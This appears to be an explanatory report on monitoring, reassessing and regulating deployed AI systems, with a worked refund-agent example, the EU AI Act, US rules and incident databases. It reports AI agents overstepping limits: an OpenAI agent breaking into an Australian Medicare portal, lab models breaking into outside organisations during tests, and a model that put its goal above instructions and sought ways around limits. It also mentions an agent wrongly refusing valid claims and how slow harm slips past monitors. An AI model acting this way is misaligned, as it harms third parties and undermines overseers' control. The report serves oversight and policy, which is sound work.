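The alarm goes off on day 9, although no single day looks unusual. A second total that adds up shortfalls in the same way would detect a fall in refunds. The retailer should track both totals, because a fall could mean the agent has started refusing valid claims.

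The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports that, with these settings, the method detects a shift of one standard deviation after an average of about 10 observations and gives a false alarm about once every 465. An ordinary chart, which raises an alarm only when one day is more than three standard deviations from normal, takes about 44 observations to detect the same shift and gives more false alarms. The chapter notes that people often run the two together because the ordinary chart detects large shifts slightly faster.

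The chapter also describes starting the total at half the limit instead of zero, to catch problems sooner just after a change. This cuts the average time to detect the shift from about 10 observations to 6 and makes false alarms only slightly more common. The retailer could do this whenever it updates the agent.

#### Where the calculation goes wrong

Real daily refunds vary by more than the square root of their average, because of weekends, sales and the January rush. If their standard deviation is 150, an extra 50 refunds a day would take about 80 days to add up to three standard deviations of the total, instead of about a week. Comparing each day with a forecast for that day of the year removes some of the variation. So does tracking the share of claims that the agent pays, because both claims and refunds rise on a busy day.

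A thief who steals slowly can also take more before being detected. The method takes about 38 days to detect an increase of half a standard deviation, or 22 refunds a day. At $200 each, the thief would take about $170,000 in that time, compared with about $94,000 for someone who took 45 refunds a day and triggered the alarm after 10 days. The limits on each customer therefore have to restrict slow theft, because monitoring the daily total detects it too late.

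An alarm doesn't show why refunds rose either. The cause may be fraud, a faulty batch of lamps or a change to the model. The retailer can narrow this down by running its fixed test claims every night. If the agent's decisions on those claims change by more than their usual random variation, something in the system is different. Otherwise, the customers or their purchases have probably changed.

### Reopening the assessment

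When monitoring finds a new failure, the retailer should fix it and then identify which step of the assessment should have predicted it. Suppose an alarm leads staff to discover that the agent used the retailer's money for refunds that outside sellers on its website should have paid. The original description assumed that the retailer sold everything itself, which was true until the marketing department invited other companies to sell there. Correcting only the refund rule would leave other questions unanswered, such as whose safety advice the agent should follow when an outside seller's heater is faulty.

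The retailer should also turn the incident into tests, much as xAI did after its July failure, when it simulated the posts and threads that had triggered Grok's behavior. Anthropic's guide advises developers to convert failures that users report into test cases, starting with those that affect users most. In a good test case, two experts would independently reach the same verdict. The guide also recommends testing the opposite situation. If the new tests only include claims that the agent should refuse, the agent may end up refusing too many.

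Once a developer trains a model on these tests, a good score on them is no longer strong evidence. The developer can keep half of the cases out of training and use that half only for checking.

#### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's July 2026 account of its long-running model is an example of the whole process, in which OpenAI paused access, built tests from the incidents, and then restored access. OpenAI found that models that did better on the new tests also behaved more safely in real use. This is encouraging, because a model may learn to avoid only the exact failure that a test was built from.

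The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for pausing and for publishing its account, but argues that it didn't address the underlying problem. He thinks the model put its goal ahead of its instructions, and that better monitoring doesn't remove that tendency. He also points out that the earlier monitoring caught the behaviour only afterwards, and that OpenAI doesn't explain why.

Settling the disagreement requires knowing how often the model still attempts unwanted actions, and OpenAI published no figures on that. Its replays measured how well the new safeguards caught those actions, so it is unclear how much the extra training reduced the attempts.

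If a refund agent sometimes pays twice by mistake, the payment system can fix the problem by rejecting the duplicates, because the agent isn't looking for another way to pay. But a model that persistently looks for ways around its limits may find a second one after its developer has closed the first. The developer should therefore track how many attempts the model makes, as well as how many succeed.

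### Privacy, cost, false alarms and late discovery

Monitoring means that a company keeps and examines what people tell its system, which may include details about their health or debts. Removing names isn't always enough to hide who they are. The NIST report cites a warning that the times and details of an agent's activities could help an outsider identify its user. The retailer can reduce the intrusion by starting with numbers, such as refunds per day, and reading conversations only in a small random sample or after an alarm. It can also delete the text after a few months. But some harm, such as bad safety advice, is visible only in the text, so a company that reads no conversations will miss it.

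Cost is also an obstacle, and some people at NIST's workshops said companies may skip monitoring because of it. Reading 500 conversations a day at three minutes each takes 25 hours, a full day's work for three or four people. *Who Drifted* assumes a cheaper arrangement, in which a weak grader checks every conversation and a strong one checks a sample. If the weak grader cost a tenth of a cent per conversation and the strong one five cents, running the weak grader on all 50,000 conversations and the strong one on 2,000 of them would cost $150 a day. By comparison, fifty undeserved refunds a day could cost $10,000.

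The more measures a company tracks, the more false alarms it gets. If the retailer tracks 20 independent measures and each gives a false alarm every 465 days, staff will get one about every 23 days. That is tolerable, but many dashboards give false alarms much more often. An ordinary statistical test run every day, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 79% chance of giving at least one in a month.

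One solution is to treat monitoring as a series of bets. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets every day, at fair odds, that the system has changed. If nothing has changed, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. Reaching $20 is therefore good evidence of a change, no matter how often someone has checked. *Who Drifted* uses a test of this kind. The retailer should also match its response to the alarm. After an unexplained rise in refunds, staff might read 50 more conversations, but after a report of a fire, they should immediately stop the agent from discussing heaters.

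The most serious objection to monitoring is that it finds harm after it has happened. Grok, for example, had been posting for 16 hours when xAI switched it off. Vadlamani and colleagues note that developers can't fully retrain a model in the time available, so they need faster fixes, such as the new instructions OpenAI gave GPT-4o while it prepared to restore the old version. These fixes help, but they can't undo an injury. For harms of that kind, the retailer has to rely on limits that work beforehand, such as passing safety questions to staff, and use monitoring to check that the limits still hold.

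### Events that should trigger a new assessment

People at NIST's workshops asked how often to re-evaluate a system, and the report leaves this as an open question. A fixed schedule alone is a poor answer, because the retailer might change its model the day after the annual review. A list of events is more useful:

| Event | What to redo |
|---|---|
| A new model, or a supplier's update to the current one | All the tests, and a review of every permission |
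| A change to the instructions, filters or connected software | The fixed test claims, and more if any decision changes |
| A new tool, permission or spending limit | The analysis of each new action, and the list of misuse cases |
| A new country, language or group of customers | The description, then a small trial |
| A new use that becomes common, or that could injure someone | The description and the failure scenarios |
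| Ten times as many conversations | The expected number of failures, and the staff needed for checks |
| A published attack on a similar system | The misuse cases and the red teaming |
| A new returns policy, product recall or type of seller | The description and the agent's instructions |
| An alarm that staff can't explain within a week | A larger sample of conversations, then the risk estimates |
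| A serious incident or near miss | Every step that should have predicted it, plus any report that the law requires |

The work of reassessment should be in proportion to the change. If correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions required a full assessment, staff would soon stop reporting such corrections. But after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. The fixed test claims take minutes, so the retailer can run them after every change, however minor.

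Some changes won't set off any of these triggers because nobody will notice them. So the retailer should also schedule a review, perhaps once a year, in which someone who didn't write the original description compares it with a week of real conversations.

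## Who must assess, and what the law requires

The developer, the deployer and outsiders each have only some of the facts that an assessment needs. Outsiders often see the harm first because it happens to them.

| | What they know | What they should pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Where the model fails in tests, and when it changes | Known failures and coming updates, to deployers |
| Deployer | Users, permissions and failures in daily use | Failures, to the developer; how to appeal to a person, to users |
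| Outsiders | Harm that neither company's records show | What happened, to either company or a regulator |

Developers and deployers both have reasons to withhold information about risks. A developer that lists its model's weaknesses may lose sales, and a deployer that reports a failure may be admitting liability. Outsiders may not even know that an AI system was involved in the failure. Several laws therefore require companies to assess risks and report incidents, but many of these duties don't apply yet.

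### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems, such as those that rank job applicants or score people for credit. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. These are the main dates as of December 2026:

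| Rule | Start |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain harmful systems, such as those that manipulate people | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Chatbots must tell people that they are AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
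| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A system put on the market before the rules for it take effect is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. Companies therefore have a reason to launch systems early and avoid significant design changes afterward.

#### Purpose, misuse and risk management

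*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the amended Act. Under the Act, a system's *intended purpose* is the use its developer specifies, including the context and conditions. Statements in advertisements count as well as those in manuals, so a developer can't promote a use in its marketing and disclaim it in the small print.

*Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use of a system outside its intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Suppose a company sells a tool that scores job applications to help recruiters decide which to read first. If busy recruiters are likely to reject low-scoring applications without reading them, the company has to assess that use too.

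For a high-risk system, the developer must identify the risks, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them. The developer must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance, and after the sale must collect data on how the system performs and update the risk assessment. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on this monitoring, including a template that companies may use.

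Under the new ban on sexual images, an image generator can be illegal even if its developer never intended it to make them. The test is whether such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, and whether the developer has taken reasonable measures to prevent them.

#### What deployers have to do

Deployers of high-risk systems will have to follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system's operation and assign competent people to oversee it. Some must also assess its effects on people's rights before first using it. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 27* gives the text of this duty, which covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

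The assessment describes how the deployer will use the system, how often, whom it could affect and harm, who will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. The deployer then sends the results to the authority, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* sets out. The deployer can reuse parts of an existing data-protection assessment. The European Commission was still collecting feedback on a draft questionnaire in November 2026, according to its *AI Scientific Panel* page.

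An ordinary company that uses AI to choose its staff doesn't have to do this rights assessment, although hiring is a high-risk use. The retailer's refund agent probably isn't high-risk. It would have to tell customers that it is AI, and consumer law would still apply to the refunds, but the AI Act wouldn't require anyone to assess wrongful refusals.

A deployer that turns a general system into a high-risk one, for example by using a chatbot to rank job applicants, takes on the developer's duties. The original developer must then explain known limitations and failure modes and provide access for testing, unless it has clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Many deployers may therefore have a supplier that does not have to give them this help.

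#### General-purpose models

The developer of a general-purpose model must document it for the companies that build on it. If the model could pose *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale harm linked to its advanced abilities, the developer must also evaluate it, protect it from theft and reduce those risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks. The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules.

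The Act requires a model's developer to consider catastrophes, and it will require the makers and deployers of high-risk systems to consider harm to individuals. But it doesn't require anyone to assess the more ordinary failures of an ordinary chatbot, even if they affect millions of people.

### Reporting deadlines and the Medicare breach

Once the high-risk rules apply, developers will have to report serious incidents to national authorities. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives deadlines of 15 days after learning of an incident in most cases, 10 days for a death, and two days for the most disruptive incidents, such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer can send an incomplete report first, but must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause until it has informed the authorities.

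The omnibus left the article's official start date at 2 August 2026 but postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, so the duty probably has no practical effect before December 2027. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, under draft guidance the deployer has to report the incident itself if the developer doesn't answer within 24 hours.

For general-purpose models with systemic risk, *Article 55* already requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets specific deadlines. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, gives the same deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

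An incident in Australia shows what such a deadline could achieve. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

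Documents released by the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts in order, make it possible to see where the time went:

| Stage | Dates (Australian time) | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Breach until OpenAI had recorded it | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 |
| Record until OpenAI told the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
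| Email until the prime minister's office knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The delay mattered, even though the agent apparently did little damage, because the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. Until OpenAI reported this, the agency couldn't fix the flaw, and a criminal could have found it too.

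A five-day deadline would have brought the report forward by at least 24 days, to 17 August at the latest. It wouldn't have shortened the first stage, because the five days start only when a company learns of an incident. OpenAI found this one by reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A reporting deadline therefore needs to be paired with a duty to monitor, so that companies can't avoid the deadline by not looking for incidents.

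The government's delay accounted for most of the last nine days. OpenAI wrote to an inbox for security tips from the public, and almost 36 hours passed before staff started processing the email. Governments could shorten this stage cheaply by publishing one emergency contact for AI incidents and having someone read the messages at night.

### Does the EU law cover harm done during testing?

The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. This exemption has become important because OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside organisations, including Hugging Face, during tests. (Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies.)

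Lawyers cited by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, think the exemption means the Act does not cover testing. The plain wording supports them, at least for a model that nobody outside the company can use yet. There is also a practical argument for exempting tests, since developers need to find out whether a model can hack before they release it, and heavy legal duties might make them test less.

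The best argument on the other side comes from Article 55, which requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. If all development were exempt, that word would have very little effect. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a similar argument from people familiar with the Commission's thinking, who say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

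The Act also excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. It defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. An accidental escape in which an agent attacks a real company fits that definition poorly, even though the attack happens in the real world.

Whether the exemption for work before release covers an incident could therefore depend on two facts. The exemption is harder to use if the model was already on sale when the company tested it, and may also be harder to use if employees were using it for real work. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the exemption ends when a company starts using a system internally, though it finds the exact boundary unclear. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) also calls the exemptions for general-purpose models vague.

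Applying the law to these incidents seems reasonable as policy. Outsiders need as much protection from a test as from a product, as the UK institute's July incident also showed. The Commission could require a developer to isolate dangerous tests without approving each one. But the EU's courts haven't settled whether the current text allows this.

#### Where the inquiries stand

Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes the first reported use of the new powers, in which the Commission asked unnamed developers for information in September. Constantin writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October the Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting about models escaping control.

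Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports that formal proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January. As of 6 December, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but it hasn't found that either company broke the law.

### The United States

The US has no general federal law that requires companies to assess AI systems before they use them. Its best-known guide, the *AI Risk Management Framework* that NIST published in January 2023, is voluntary. It has four functions:

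- *Govern* means deciding who is responsible for risks and how much risk the organisation will accept.
- *Map* means describing the setting, the people affected and the possible harms.
- *Measure* means testing and tracking those risks.
- *Manage* means deciding what to do about them.

After mapping, an organisation should know enough to make a first decision about whether to go ahead. This is useful because a team that has already spent a year building a system will find it harder to stop. But the framework doesn't set risk thresholds, so two companies can follow it and still accept very different risks.

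Federal agencies have firmer rules under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before deploying such a system, agencies must test it in conditions like those of its intended use and write an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose, data, possible effects and costs, and the results of an independent review. Agencies must also monitor the system, train its operators and offer people a way to appeal.

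The memorandum gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for example if meeting it would increase risk overall, and the agency must publish a summary of its waivers. The rules don't apply to private companies, but a company that sells to the government may have to supply the evidence.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of the most advanced models. Those with revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and summarise the results when they release a model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally, which addresses part of the problem in dispute in the EU. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

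California's developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the law defines such incidents so narrowly that developers won't have to report many of the warnings that come before an injury. Loss of control, for example, counts only if it causes death or injury. A breach like the one in Australia, which injured no one, probably wouldn't qualify unless a model also deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

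### The international standard

The main international standard for AI impact assessment is ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025. It advises organisations on when to assess a system, who should approve the result and what to record. The record includes intended uses, foreseeable misuse, the place of deployment, the people affected, and likely benefits and harms. A deployer in a country without an AI law could use the standard as an outline for its own assessment.

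ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance, so a company can't get a certificate for following it. Companies can get one for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on managing AI that requires impact assessments as part of a wider system. A certificate means an auditor found that the company has a process for assessing risk, but it doesn't show that any particular product is safe.

### What incident databases can show

Reports required by law mostly go to governments, which may keep them confidential. Public databases fill some of the gap. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, to the AI Incident Database, whose editors check submissions and group those about the same event. The OECD's monitor finds and sorts news coverage automatically, so it covers more events but with less checking.

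These databases are useful for finding out what can go wrong, but not for estimating how often it does, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported or how many times people used similar systems without trouble.

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, for example, counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The increase doesn't show whether AI became safer or more dangerous, because AI use may have grown even faster and journalists may have become more interested in AI failures. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023 and 300 million in December 2024. If all AI use had grown that fast, incidents per user would have fallen by almost half, though ChatGPT isn't a good measure of all AI use.

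Late disclosure also distorts the figures. Anyone who counted the summer's incidents in August 2026 would have missed the Medicare breach, which wasn't yet public.

Companies that look hard for failures can appear worse than those that don't. By mid-October 2026, according to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. A rival with no published cases might have safer agents, or it might never have searched its records. Dividing 19 by the number of runs OpenAI reviewed would give a failure rate only if the company had found and published every case.

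Regulators could make incident counts more useful by requiring companies to report how much people used a system and how thoroughly the company looked for failures. They could then estimate how often a system fails from, say, ten incidents in a million monitored tasks, which they can't do from ten news stories.

### Do required assessments change decisions?

The most common complaint about required assessments is that they can become paperwork that nobody reads, as some safety cases do. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), from the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, criticises the EU's rights assessments for their limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. The EU's rights agency, FRA, warns that developers can avoid the main duties by deciding that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, unless authorities check how they use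 this exception.

The EU's high-risk rules are too new to show whether organisations comply, but experience with an older law suggests that many don't do even the paperwork. New York City has enforced a law since July 2023 that requires employers to publish a yearly bias audit of certain automated hiring tools. In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, because some had no such tool and employers have wide discretion to decide that theirs isn't covered. That discretion is a serious weakness, because outsiders can't tell whether an employer that publishes no audit is breaking the law.

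Enforcement was also weak. In a December 2025 audit, New York's state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

Who does the assessment seems to matter a lot. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan (2008) compared two US departments that planned to use radio chips in travel documents and had to write privacy assessments under the same law. The Department of Homeland Security, which had an experienced privacy officer with real influence, dealt with privacy much better than the State Department, which changed its passport design after public objections. The comparison shows that the same legal requirement can produce very different results, though two cases can't prove what caused the difference.

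Defenders of required assessments can cite Amsterdam, which wanted a fairer algorithm for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. According to MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw (2025), the city tested for bias, consulted people who received benefits and corrected a bias against migrants. It dropped the project after a pilot on real applications, in which new biases appeared and the algorithm did no better than caseworkers.

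The Amsterdam case is good evidence that an assessment can stop a launch, but it is weaker evidence for what a legal duty would achieve elsewhere, because the city chose to be unusually careful. Benefit recipients objected before the pilot, but the city went ahead and changed its mind only after it had results from real use. A law that required a written description but no trial might have allowed the algorithm to launch.

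The paperwork itself has more modest benefits. Courts, journalists and later staff can compare a written assessment with what happened. Like a premortem, it can also make it easier for an employee to raise doubts about a launch. These benefits depend on someone outside the team being able to read the answers. To test whether assessments do more than this, regulators could publish each year how many led an organisation to change, delay or cancel a system.
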